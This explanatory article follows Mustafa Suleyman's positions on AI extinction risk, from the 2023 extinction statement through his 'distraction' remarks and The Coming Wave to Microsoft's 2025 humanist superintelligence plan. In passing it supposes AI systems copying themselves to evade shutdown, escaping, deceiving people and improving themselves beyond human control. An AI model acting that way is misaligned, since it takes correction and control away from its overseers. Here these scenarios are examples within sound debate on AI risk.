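# Mustafa Suleyman on AI extinction risk and near-term harms

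## The May 2023 extinction statement and what signing it meant

Mustafa Suleyman, the British entrepreneur who runs Microsoft AI, dropped out of Oxford at 19, helped set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims, and worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Google bought the company in 2014, and Suleyman led its work on applying its methods in Google's products and in hospitals until 2019, when he moved to a policy job at Google. He left in 2022 to found Inflection AI with Karén Simonyan and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Their product was Pi, a chatbot for conversation and emotional support. Microsoft hired him in March 2024 to run Microsoft AI, then a new unit. Since November 2025 he has also led a team there working on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks.

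In May 2023, while running Inflection, Suleyman signed a one-sentence public statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. By September, in interviews for his book *The Coming Wave*, he was calling the preoccupation with superintelligence a distraction. Whether these positions conflict depends on what signing committed him to, which was less than the headlines suggested.

Several terms recur in his remarks and in those of his critics, and people often blur them.

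- Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans, for instance through an engineered virus that nobody survives. Existential risk is broader. It also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of human control, with people still alive.
- Near-term harms are the damage AI does now or within a few years, such as misinformation, bias and lost jobs. Speaking at The Economic Club of New York (2023) that October, Suleyman gave the example of people in full-time relationships with chatbots, whom he numbered in the millions.
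- Misuse means people using AI to do serious harm on purpose. At the same event he described somebody without training in biology making a dangerous pathogen with an AI system as coach.
- Autonomy risk is harm from an AI system that acts against human efforts to control it, with no person directing it to do harm. A system that copied itself to outside servers to avoid a shutdown would be a case.
- Containment means keeping a technology or an AI system secure and under human control. Suleyman likes to point to aviation, where pilots need licences and regulators check every component.
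- Alignment means making an AI system's aims fit human interests, so that it does not want to do harm. Developers who train a chatbot to prefer an honest answer to a flattering one are working on alignment. If they cut off its internet access instead, they are containing it.

### The sentence and its signatories

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale AI risks, released the statement on 30 May 2023. Signatories endorsed a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

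The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is more than twice as long as the statement itself, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. In it, the organisers wrote that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were already discussing many urgent risks from AI, but that people still found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. They hoped to open up that discussion and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. Common knowledge requires each person who holds a view to know that the others hold it too. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that the letter was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such worries only in private (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*).

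Roose put the number of signatories at more than 350. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists people who wrote several standard textbooks and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. No leader from Meta signed, and neither did Yann LeCun, its head of AI research, who had shared the award with Hinton and Bengio.

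The Center for AI Safety sorts its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and it lists Suleyman in the second group as CEO of Inflection AI. The grouping matters little, since Sam Altman of OpenAI is also in the second group, while Hassabis is listed as a scientist. Suleyman's name already appears in an archived copy of the center's page from 31 May, so he signed before the release or within about a day of it. All three founders of DeepMind were on the list, as were two senior executives of Suleyman's future employer, Microsoft: chief technology officer Kevin Scott and chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz.

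### What a signature committed anyone to

Two months earlier, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers had signed a longer letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models. Few people at the leading laboratories signed it, and Altman complained that it lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, came up with the idea of a single-sentence statement. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was kept short to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them. He thought a list of 30 interventions would have diluted the message.

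The sentence commits its signatories to little, by design. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, which is compatible with continuing to build the technology, as most of the executives who signed were doing. The signatories call the task "a" global priority, not the first one. "Alongside" groups AI with pandemics and nuclear war without ranking them, though the organisers' own headline went further and described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about size. The sentence contains no probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would come about. It also doesn't mention near-term harms, so signing it did not mean ranking extinction above them.

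The statement doesn't say how likely extinction is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a thousand could sign it in good conscience, since that chance of losing eight billion people comes to eight million expected deaths. Someone who puts it at one in two could also sign, but would probably run an AI company very differently.

Two people could sign the statement for very different reasons. One might be a virologist who thinks AI systems are tools with no aims of their own and regards talk of machines taking over as science fiction. She fears that, perhaps within five years, a chatbot could guide an angry amateur through the design of a virus worse than any in nature. She wants companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and AI developers to remove dangerous laboratory know-how from their models. The other might be a computer scientist who thinks the police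 can handle angry amateurs. He expects that in twenty or thirty years some laboratory will build a system that rewrites its own code, pursues a goal nobody intended and treats people as obstacles. He wants limits on self-improving systems and far more research on alignment.

She fears misuse, he fears autonomy risk, and each thinks the other is worrying about the wrong thing. DNA screening would do little about his scenario, and limits on self-improvement would do little about hers. Both can sign without hesitation because the statement doesn't mention anything they disagree about.

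Real signatories differed at least as much. Scott Niekum, who runs a robotics and AI safety laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told NPR in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023) that his worries ranged from near-term effects on minority populations to long-term catastrophe. Two days after the statement's release, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction at all. He had read the statement as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, as a risk worth taking seriously but not panicking over, and thought the world could surely spend as much effort on it as on future pandemics. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements.

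Schneier's case shows that a signature is a poor guide to what the signer believes, though it is a somewhat better guide to what the signer can fairly be held to. Schneier more or less took his signature back. On a plain reading, anyone who signed and did not do so has asserted that extinction from AI is a real enough possibility to be worth reducing, and that the world's governments and companies should treat reducing it as a priority. Suleyman is answerable for those two claims, but not for a forecast or a theory of how AI would kill people, and he did not endorse a pause.

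### Objections at the time

Many critics thought the statement would pull attention away from harms AI was already causing. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, named propaganda and bias as the neglected problems. He also argued that a risk can be "societal-scale", the statement's term, without being existential. Social media had frayed social bonds and damaged young people's mental health without threatening human survival, and he was more worried about AI doing something similar. The computational linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should be concerned with the real harms corporations do in the name of AI, not with Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films.

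Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan put the case more carefully, in a passage that Schneier quoted with approval. They guessed that most signatories believed runaway AI was still some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. If so, they argued, more urgent risks deserve more weight. They added that existing systems already cause concentrated harm and are sure to worsen inequality, and that governments and companies can use them to undermine freedom. This is a good argument against the computer scientist imagined above, but a much weaker one against the virologist, whose scenario doesn't need runaway AI and who expects trouble within five years.

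Hendrycks answered that societies can do both. In the press release he listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks and asked governments and industry to "also" confront the threat to human existence. Elsewhere he called it a matter of "yes/and", not "either/or". Meyer raised a similar worry with Bill McKibben, the climate campaigner, who had signed even though AI might draw attention away from his own cause. McKibben replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

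Hendrycks's answer seems right as a reading of the sentence, but the critics were talking about attention, which depends on more than the wording. Schneier had meant to endorse the comparison, and he was surprised that the New York Times and the BBC both led with extinction. That is modest evidence for the critics, though it does not show that anybody neglected bias or propaganda as a result.

Other critics suspected commercial motives. The Los Angeles Times, in *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), cited a March column by Brian Merchant, who argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for a man in Altman's position, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that the center's funding was opaque and speculated about a link between the campaign and AI executives' calls for regulation.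 Meyer thought the statement appealed to people like Altman because it was vague enough to let them talk up the technology without accepting any limit on what they did next.

The suspicion about regulation is that companies will shape the rules meant to restrain them, which is known as regulatory capture. Heavy compliance costs can put a new firm out of business but only inconvenience a large one, so established firms may welcome them. Readers debated this in the comments on *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers' announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. One replied that most of the signatories were academics, who had no such firms to protect. Another answered that professors also benefit, because a distant risk lets them sign a statement without changing their own work.

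The reply about academics does not apply to Suleyman, who was selling an AI product. Inflection had launched Pi exactly four weeks before the statement came out. His sales pitch, though, was close to the reverse of the one Merchant described. Kahn (2023), in *DeepMind cofounder’s new A.I. chatbot is a good listener*, found it jarring to hear Suleyman talk up his chatbot's limits while rival start-ups boasted of what theirs could do. By October he had dropped that modesty and was telling the Economic Club that Inflection would beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on every benchmark by the end of the year. He also said there that AI companies should have to spend a fifth of their research budgets on safety, with auditors checking. That rule would have cost his own company money, whereas signing the statement cost it nothing. None of this settles his motive, and he has been fairly open about his commercial stake.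 When he argued that developers should stop publishing the most powerful models for anyone to download, he conceded that coming from him this was "a bit of a total conflict of interest".

### Did Suleyman explain his signature?

Suleyman does not appear to have explained publicly why he signed the statement. An August 2023 Effective Altruism Forum thread, *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI*, collected what contributors could find of his views on safety and recorded his signature in a single line, without comment.

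Suleyman came closest to giving a reason for signing in a 1 September 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*. He called misuse and autonomy "really fundamentally different". He saw misuse as the concern for the next few years, and an AI system acting against human control as something to think about in ten years or more. He saw no evidence yet that developers had to slow down because of the latter. But he also said he was giving "a nontrivial percentage to some kind of existential threat over a decade", and that this was in itself a serious risk. He thought two capabilities could bring that threat sooner: systems that set their own goals and act without oversight, and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own code or training so that each version helps to build a stronger one. He said Inflection was working on neither.

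Six weeks later, at the Economic Club, he focused on misuse. He argued that if one person in 100 million wanted to engineer a strain of Covid ten times more transmissible, falling costs would eventually give that person the means. He thought taking such outcomes seriously was rational, not "doom-erism".

On this evidence, Suleyman agreed with the virologist about the next few years and partly with the computer scientist about the 2030s, and either view would have been reason enough to sign. Neither remark is about everyone dying, though. Most people would probably survive the Covid strain he described, and "some kind of existential threat" could also mean collapse or loss of control. He may have signed as Schneier did, more for the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war than for the word "extinction", but that is a guess.

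## The 2023 remarks that existential risk is a distraction

In two interviews in September 2023, Suleyman called talk of superintelligence or existential risk a distraction. He was promoting *The Coming Wave*, a book he wrote with Michael Bhaskar on the dangers of AI and biotechnology. He had signed the extinction statement little more than three months earlier.

### What he said and to whom

He made the earlier remark in the 1 September interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit whose podcast has a large following among people who worry about AI. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, asked which arguments had made sceptics in the technology industry take the risks seriously. Suleyman answered that national security officials were more sober than Silicon Valley, and that the way to reach them was to talk about misuse, because they already thought about terrorists and hostile states. He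 said the "obsession with superintelligence" had not worked and called it a "seismic distraction", if not a disservice, because it led people in policy circles to decide that the subject was speculative and not for them.

Suleyman was especially tired of a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent system told to make paperclips turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. He complained that officials who had barely heard of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do any mental task at least as well as people) all seemed to know this story.

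Two weeks later he was blunter, telling Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review that "the existential-risk stuff has been a completely bonkers distraction" and that there were "like 101 more practical issues" to discuss. He named privacy, bias, facial recognition and online moderation. Confino repeated the remarks in a Fortune article on 19 September, *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*.

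The conversation with Heaven was largely about regulation, which Suleyman thought governments were perfectly able to manage. He also proposed restricting recursive self-improvement, saying that letting an AI system update its own code should perhaps require a licence, as handling anthrax or nuclear materials does. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder has a simple solution to make sure AI doesn't kill* (2023) quoted him as wanting limits that an AI "can't cross", with "provable safety" from the code up to the incentives of the companies. Protecting privacy or reducing bias doesn't require such a licence. The obvious reason for one is the fear that people will lose control of a system that rewrites itself, which is a large part of the existential risk he had just called a distraction.

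His two complaints also differ in what they assume about officials. On 1 September he said that talk of superintelligence put officials off, so that they ignored AI risk altogether, and he wanted advocates to talk about misuse instead. To Heaven he suggested that existential risk was taking up attention that near-term harms deserved, which assumes that officials were listening too much to warnings about it.

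By September 2023, Britain had called a global summit on AI safety, so its government was not dismissing existential risk as speculation. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign policy think tank, observed that Britain had built the summit around "safety", a word often associated with fears of superintelligence, rather than around privacy, labour or human rights. Carnegie shared Suleyman's worry about distraction and wanted leaders to concentrate on more certain problems. Suleyman partly conceded that opinion had shifted when he agreed with Wiblin that superintelligence sounded less crazy after a year of rapid progress. He said that such talk had been premature as late as 2020 and had isolated people whom safety advocates wanted on their side. His 80,000 Hours remark was therefore in good part a complaint about the previous decade.

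### Why he preferred to argue from misuse

Put together from his answers to Wiblin, the argument runs as follows:

1. Misuse is the danger of the next few years.
2. Autonomy risk is about a decade away.
3. Officials take misuse seriously and dismiss superintelligence as speculation.
4. People who want governments to act should therefore talk about misuse.

The conclusion concerns what to say to officials. It doesn't follow that autonomy risk is unreal, or that researchers should stop working on it.

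Suleyman worried more about the misuse of future models than of those available in 2023. He thought that Meta's release of Llama 2, a model anyone could download, had not materially raised the risk of catastrophe, and that it was good to have such models available. But he thought models a hundred to ten thousand times larger might give individuals the kind of power that only organisations or states had held before.

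Suleyman's ten-year estimate for autonomy risk was loose. He told Wiblin that he meant a medium term that was hard to predict, not ten years as opposed to eight or twelve. He recalled a 2011 conference in Oxford where participants passed round a sheet of paper and wrote down when they expected AGI. The guesses varied hugely, and he thought the field was still bad at making them. That uncertainty is a reason for modesty, but it also weakens his argument, because a risk roughly estimated to be ten years away might be only five years away.

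Suleyman thought the danger could come sooner if developers built systems that set their own goals or improved themselves. In Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), he described self-improvement as closing a loop and taking the human out of it.

Wiblin objected that many developers were already trying to build autonomous agents. He also asked how a ten-year wait fitted with Suleyman's forecast that within about two years an AI system might turn $100,000 into $1 million by running an online business. Suleyman replied that a person would still have to register the company and manage the bank account. He added that early work on autonomy would start a path towards an existential threat, though it would not necessarily be one itself.

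Suleyman's argument depends on a sharp distinction between a system that pursues goals people give it, which he expected soon, and a system that chooses its own goals, which he thought dangerous and distant. The distinction is less helpful than it seems because a system could also do harm while pursuing a goal it was given. In Bostrom's story, somebody tells the machine to make paperclips, and the disaster comes from how effectively it does so. An agent told to make a million dollars could go wrong in the same way on a smaller scale, for instance by defrauding its customers.

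Two episodes described in *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman's book with Bhaskar, also count against his claim about what persuades people. A few years after DeepMind began, he gave a talk to a dozen leading technology founders and executives. He warned of lost privacy, misinformation, cyberweapons and mass unemployment, and ended with a picture of an angry mob from *The Simpsons*. The audience stared at him blankly and assured him that solutions had always turned up. At a later seminar, shortly before the Covid pandemic, a professor argued that cheap DNA synthesisers had probably made it possible for one person to kill a billion people. That audience squirmed and looked for reasons why it could not be true, then went out for pizza.

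Suleyman calls this reaction pessimism aversion, the tendency to look away from a frightening conclusion. But the founders dismissed near-term harms and the people at the seminar dismissed misuse; nobody in either story was talking about superintelligence. His advice may still be right for national security officials, whose job is to think about attacks, but the stories suggest that people resisted talk of superintelligence partly because it was bad news.

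### The missing middle and the case for containment

About a month into the book tour, VentureBeat asked Suleyman for the silliest AI risk scenarios he had heard. He said the darker scenarios about superintelligence were not the most pressing and could be "way over the top", but that he would hesitate to call anyone silly "when so much is so unknown". He said even a distant, small or unlikely risk deserved some precaution.

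When asked which risk people underestimated, Suleyman described a "whole middle layer" between far-off superintelligence and present harms such as biased algorithms. He said AI would help everyone achieve their goals over the next few years, including people whose goals are terrible. Plenty of people were already working on the two extremes, he said, but everyone had missed the middle. He had told Heaven nearly the opposite, offering bias as an example of what people should be discussing more.

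Not everyone had missed it. The Center for AI Safety had listed malicious use among the immediate risks when it released the extinction statement, and Suleyman himself told Wiblin that AI companies had all raised biological and chemical weapons with the authorities. His complaint about the vocabulary is stronger. *The Coming Wave*, Bhaskar and Suleyman's summary of their book for the Next Big Idea Club, criticises the debate for splitting between today's chatbots and a hazy future AGI. It proposes the term "artificial capable intelligence" for systems that can carry out complex tasks with little supervision, which the two men expected within two to five years. The same system might organise a retirement party, run a hospital or plan an invasion.

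The book's argument begins with the history of technology. *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave* (Rowe, 2025) reprints a passage on how inventors lose control of what they make. Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified that most buyers wanted music. Useful technologies get cheaper and spread, and Suleyman expects AI and synthetic biology (the design of new organisms) to spread faster than anything before them, driven by money, national rivalry and an open research culture.

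Suleyman and Bhaskar think this leaves the world with a choice of disasters. If everyone has access to such tools, someone will eventually use them to start a pandemic or wreck essential systems. Watching everyone all the time to prevent that would produce a surveillance state. They argue that stopping development altogether is unlikely, and that societies that stop advancing tend to collapse. They look for a "narrow path" through containment, which in the book means the ability to monitor, limit and if necessary shut down whole technologies. They insist that containment must be possible, although they admit it doesn't look that way.

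The book sets out ten measures, from the design of the systems outwards to international politics:

1. Technical safety research on the scale of the Apollo programme.
2. Audits to check that safety measures work.
3. Choke points in the supply of technology, such as export controls, to buy time.
4. Critics who help to build the technology instead of commenting from outside.
5. Companies that answer to more than profit.
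6. Governments that license and monitor AI and build some of it themselves.
7. Treaties comparable to those on nuclear weapons.
8. A culture in which developers own up to failures, as airlines do after crashes.
9. Popular movements that demand controls.
10. Coordination, so that the other nine reinforce one another.

In their 2024 review, *AI's Wave*, Mitcham and Fuchs found many of these naive. They borrowed the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and raising people out of poverty. Apollo was difficult, but everyone could tell whether an astronaut had landed, whereas people disagree about what success in AI safety would be. *Book review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, raised a similar worry, that a single large project might crowd out unusual ideas when nobody yet knows which questions matter.

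The same reviewer noticed that the book has only one sentence on avoiding autonomy and recursive self-improvement. That is odd, because Suleyman told Wiblin to track these two capabilities and proposed a licence for one of them, but it fits his preference for talking about misuse. The book does mention worse outcomes. The reviewer found a mention of "an existential risk to the species", and a reader's *Notes about The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman* quote a warning that humanity may "no longer be at the top of the food chain".

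### The challenge over Inflection's training runs

Suleyman wanted to buy time, the third measure on the list, yet Inflection was building one of the world's largest supercomputers and might within 18 months train a model with 10 or 100 times the computing power behind GPT-4. Wiblin said that many of his listeners had asked, in various forms, whether Suleyman was speeding up the race towards the capabilities he feared.

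Suleyman didn't think so, and he gave Wiblin several reasons. He said the main threat was the spread of power to many people, not the existence of large models. He was not in the "intelligence explosion camp" and did not believe that a model would suddenly escape, deceive people and acquire resources just because a company had trained it. He thought such talk treated models too much like people, and he called it a distraction too. He said commercial and geopolitical incentives were so strong that others would build the models whether or not he took part. Taking part gave him a say, as when Inflection joined six other companies in making voluntary safety commitments at the White House that July. He promised to step back from specific capabilities, such as autonomy and recursive self-improvement, when that became necessary.

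He said Inflection could succeed without either: "we're not an AGI company; we're not trying to build a superintelligence". He took the opposite course at Microsoft two years later. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was a personal assistant that the company had deliberately kept from being general.

His first reason is weaker than it sounds. Suleyman also told Wiblin that he expected freely downloadable models to stay two to three years behind the best private ones. If so, a company that advances the best private models also brings forward the date when everyone has the same power, which was what he feared most. His answer therefore depends on the claim that rivals would have advanced just as far without him. That may be roughly true for a firm of 40 people, but every laboratory can say the same, and only a handful of companies then carried out the largest training runs and might have agreed to slow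 down.

### Can the remarks be squared with the signature?

Timing explains part of it, since someone can think that extinction from AI deserves serious effort and still want officials to deal with nearer problems first. His ten-year estimate supports this reading. But if a threat has a nontrivial chance of arriving within a decade, as he said, it is hardly a distraction, particularly if preventing it takes years of research. Wiblin put this to him at the end of the interview, and Suleyman conceded the point completely. He called misalignment a "super critical issue" and said it needed ten times as many people.

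Perhaps he also had a different route to catastrophe in mind. Someone who fears engineered pandemics can sign a statement about extinction and still find the paperclip scenario ridiculous. The book's list of extreme risks includes engineered pandemics, automated wars and huge cyberattacks, and Suleyman and Bhaskar write that even a slim chance of such outcomes "requires urgent attention", which is much the same reasoning as the statement's. This reconciles the 80,000 Hours remark with the signature quite well, because in that remark he attacked the obsession with superintelligence and recommended talking about misuse. It doesn't explain why he dismissed "the existential-risk stuff" to Heaven without excepting pandemics, and offered privacy and online moderation as the alternatives. The seminar's figure was also a billion deaths, which would be the worst disaster in history but would leave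 most people alive.

When Wiblin pressed him on misalignment, Suleyman apologised for seeming to trivialise it and said he had been talking about "the tactics of talking about these things publicly". The context supports this explanation, since the question had been how to persuade sceptics. But he also had a substantive objection to the intelligence explosion, saying that people who feared it had the wrong picture of how AI systems behave. And if talk of superintelligence and takeover puts officials off, it is strange that he signed a public statement with "extinction" in its first few words, unless he thought the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war would make up for it.

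Either tactics or a wish to please his listeners would explain why Suleyman was more dismissive to a technology magazine than to an audience of AI safety enthusiasts. He told Wiblin that he had long been a fan of the podcast "and the movement". The VentureBeat interview is some evidence against the second explanation, because he was addressing a general business audience and declined an open invitation to mock.

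Commercial interest is harder to rule out. OODA Loop's *DeepMind's cofounder* (2023) reproduces the opening of Heaven's article, which mentions that Inflection had raised a large sum and held one of the world's largest stocks of specialised AI chips. Suleyman wanted limits on freely downloadable models, which Inflection didn't publish, and on self-improving systems, which it wasn't building. He considered large training runs safe, and Inflection was pursuing those as fast as it could buy chips. Two weeks after telling Wiblin that Inflection was not working on autonomy, he told Heaven that the future lay in "interactive AI", bots that carry out tasks by calling on other software and other people. But he also told Wiblin that the law should require audits of the size of each company's latest model, which would have applied to Inflection too, and he volunteered how many chips Inflection had.

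None of this shows that he said things he didn't believe. But if he meant the remark to Heaven literally, it conflicts with his signature, since he had asked the world to make the risk of extinction a global priority and was now calling discussion of existential risk bonkers. He was most likely exaggerating. He asked for an anthrax-style licence in the same conversation, and a few weeks later he told VentureBeat that it was better to be careful with a powerful and poorly understood technology than to dismiss its risks outright.

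## The November 2025 plan for humanist superintelligence

In an essay on 6 November 2025, Suleyman announced that Microsoft would build superintelligence. He wrote that nobody he had met could say how to keep such a system safe, and he proposed building a more limited kind, which he called humanist superintelligence.

### How Microsoft came to form the team

When Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024, a contract with OpenAI prevented the company from pursuing AGI on its own. He told Bloomberg (2025) that the two companies had agreed in 2019 that OpenAI would build AGI while Microsoft supplied chips and data centres and received a licence to the models. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the deal also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model.

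Microsoft (2025) announced a revised agreement on 28 October that lifted the ban, so it may now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. It keeps its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 and holds a stake of roughly 27% in the company, worth about $135 billion. Limits on computing power still apply if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has achieved it, but these limits are far above what the leading models of 2025 needed.

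Nine days later Suleyman announced the team, with Simonyan, his co-founder at Inflection, as chief scientist. He gave the business reasons in June 2026, in Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*. Microsoft had decided early in 2025 to build its own leading models, because he expected superintelligence to be the most valuable technology ever and did not want the company to depend on a supplier for it. The essay came after that decision and explained what kind of system Microsoft meant to build.

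### The argument of the essay

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) defines humanist superintelligence as very advanced AI that always works in service of people. He pictures systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", with limits on their autonomy.

Suleyman rejects "binaries of boom and doom", though his essay is strongly optimistic in some places and pessimistic in others. He looks forward to cheap and abundant clean energy before 2040 and calls the coming decade possibly the most productive in history. He also asks how certain anyone can be that we won't lose control of AI. To combine the two outlooks, he puts avoiding harm first and accelerating second.

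Suleyman's gloomier argument is that a superintelligence of the usual kind would keep improving itself, so a developer who had made it safe once would have to keep doing so "in perpetuity". Every other laboratory, start-up and government would have to succeed as well. Suppose ten developers each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of losing control of such a system. If those chances were independent, the odds of at least one failure within fifty years would be about 39%. Suleyman gives no figures, but this accumulating risk is why he thinks being careful most of the time won't be enough.

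The argument may be too pessimistic, because a single failure need not be a disaster if well-controlled systems could detect and stop a rogue one. Suleyman doesn't discuss that possibility. He writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert has given him a reassuring answer, and he invites rebuttals.

Suleyman concludes that the world should consider every route, including routes away from superintelligence and towards "an altogether alternative form of it". In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, a version for the opinion site Project Syndicate, Suleyman (2025) is firmer about the form: "we must focus on domain-specific superintelligence". He thinks a series of specialised systems would be easier to align and contain.

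### The medical example

Suleyman's main evidence is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft AI. He writes that it solved 85% of the case challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors "max out at about 20%" and order many more expensive tests.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, which Suleyman co-authored. They turned 304 published cases into exercises in which a doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before naming a disease. One language model holds the case file and releases findings only on request, and another grades the answer. MAI-DxO has a single model play a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who objects to wasteful tests.

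| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The essay misdescribes these results in two ways. The doctors' average was about 20%, and the best reached 41%. Their tests also cost less than half as much as those in MAI-DxO's 85% setting. MAI-DxO beat the doctors on both accuracy and cost only in its budget setting.

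The conditions were also hard on the doctors. All 21 were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. The journal chooses these cases because they are difficult. None of the patients was healthy, so the exercise could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. Nori and colleagues acknowledge all this. The fourfold lead is still impressive, but a hospital can't tell from it how well the system would do with everyday patients.

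The o3 result is the most awkward one for Suleyman's plan, because it shows that his best example of a narrow system is a general model with medical instructions. OpenAI built o3 as a general-purpose model, and it solved 78.6% of the cases without Microsoft's additions. The panel of five doctors added at most about seven percentage points, though it also saved money.

### The "anti-goal" and the promise to stop

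The week after the essay, Suleyman appeared on the podcast Silicon Valley Girl. He said that a superintelligence that improved itself, set its own goals and acted independently of people would be very hard to contain or align, and so "should be the anti-goal" (transcript in The Singju Post, *The Next 10 Years Will Change Humanity Forever*, 2025).

On the day of the launch, Suleyman told a reporter that better performance would come from recursive self-improvement (RSI), and that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should". The remark is in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), where he also calls himself and his colleagues "accelerationists" who accept some constraints.

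Perhaps he meant that AI can help researchers improve the next model while they stay in charge, and that the anti-goal is a system that does so without them. That distinction is reasonable, but Axios reported no rule for how Microsoft applies it. The position is also very different from the one he held in 2023, when he wanted a licence for systems that update their own code and said Inflection was not working on them.

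In December, Suleyman promised that Microsoft would stop developing any system with "the potential to run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). In the written version of the interview, the promise holds until Microsoft can prove the system will remain safe. He called containment and alignment "red lines" and agreed that Microsoft would not release a superintelligence before it was confident of controlling it. He expected systems that set their own goals, improve their own code and act autonomously to start emerging within five years, or maybe ten. He wanted audits and wanted companies to declare how close they were to each of these capabilities.

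Taken literally, this promise is demanding because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, and he had just written that nobody has a reassuring answer. But he didn't tell Bloomberg what would count as proof or who would check it. Microsoft also decides for itself which systems could run away. If it regards humanist superintelligence as controllable by definition, the promise will never apply to anything it builds.

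### What had changed since 2023

In 2023 Suleyman stressed misuse and treated loss of control as a matter for the following decade. The November 2025 essay treats loss of control as the main danger and covers misuse in half a sentence about "bad actors and the crazy garage tinkerers". Suleyman had earlier called the obsession with superintelligence a distraction and said that Inflection was not trying to build a superintelligence, but his team now had the word in its name.

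His forecast had hardly changed. In 2023 he put autonomy risk about ten years away, or roughly 2033, and the range he gave Bloomberg was 2030 to 2035. A new timetable therefore doesn't explain the change of emphasis. But his job had changed, and by late 2025 several of Microsoft's rivals were openly pursuing superintelligence.

Suleyman also used "containment" more narrowly on the podcast than he had in *The Coming Wave*, where it applied to whole technologies. He described it as making sure that AI systems have limited scope, check in with their users and work on their behalf, much of which a good product designer could do. His demand in the essay that every developer on Earth keep its systems under control forever is closer to the book's meaning.

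### Can narrow systems deliver the benefits?

AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has been enormously useful to biologists, and nobody worries that it will escape human control. A system that is superhuman at one thing and ignorant of everything else has little of the knowledge needed to deceive people or acquire resources.

Suleyman gives medicine, clean energy and an AI companion for everyone as three examples of what humanist superintelligence is for. Separate specialised programs might well design batteries and run electricity grids. The companion would have to be extremely general, because it is supposed to teach, organise, get things done and offer emotional support. Medicine falls somewhere in between. Nori and colleagues attribute their results to models that combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth, so a system that knew only cardiology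 would presumably have done much worse.

Narrowness also does nothing to prevent misuse. An AI system that was superhuman only at designing viruses would count as "domain-specific", and it is what Suleyman feared most in 2023. He claims only that specialised systems pose "less severe" alignment and containment problems, which seems right for autonomy risk.

Microsoft may not be confining itself to such systems. When Bloomberg asked what the new OpenAI agreement changed, Suleyman said his team could now work on methods with the potential to exceed human performance at all tasks. In the essay, he had contrasted his approach with AI "designed to beat all humans at all tasks".

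### The models of June 2026

Microsoft AI announced seven models at the company's developer conference on 2 June 2026. Five fit the domain-specific ideal well, since they generate images, transcribe speech or produce speech. The other two are MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small coding model, and MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model.

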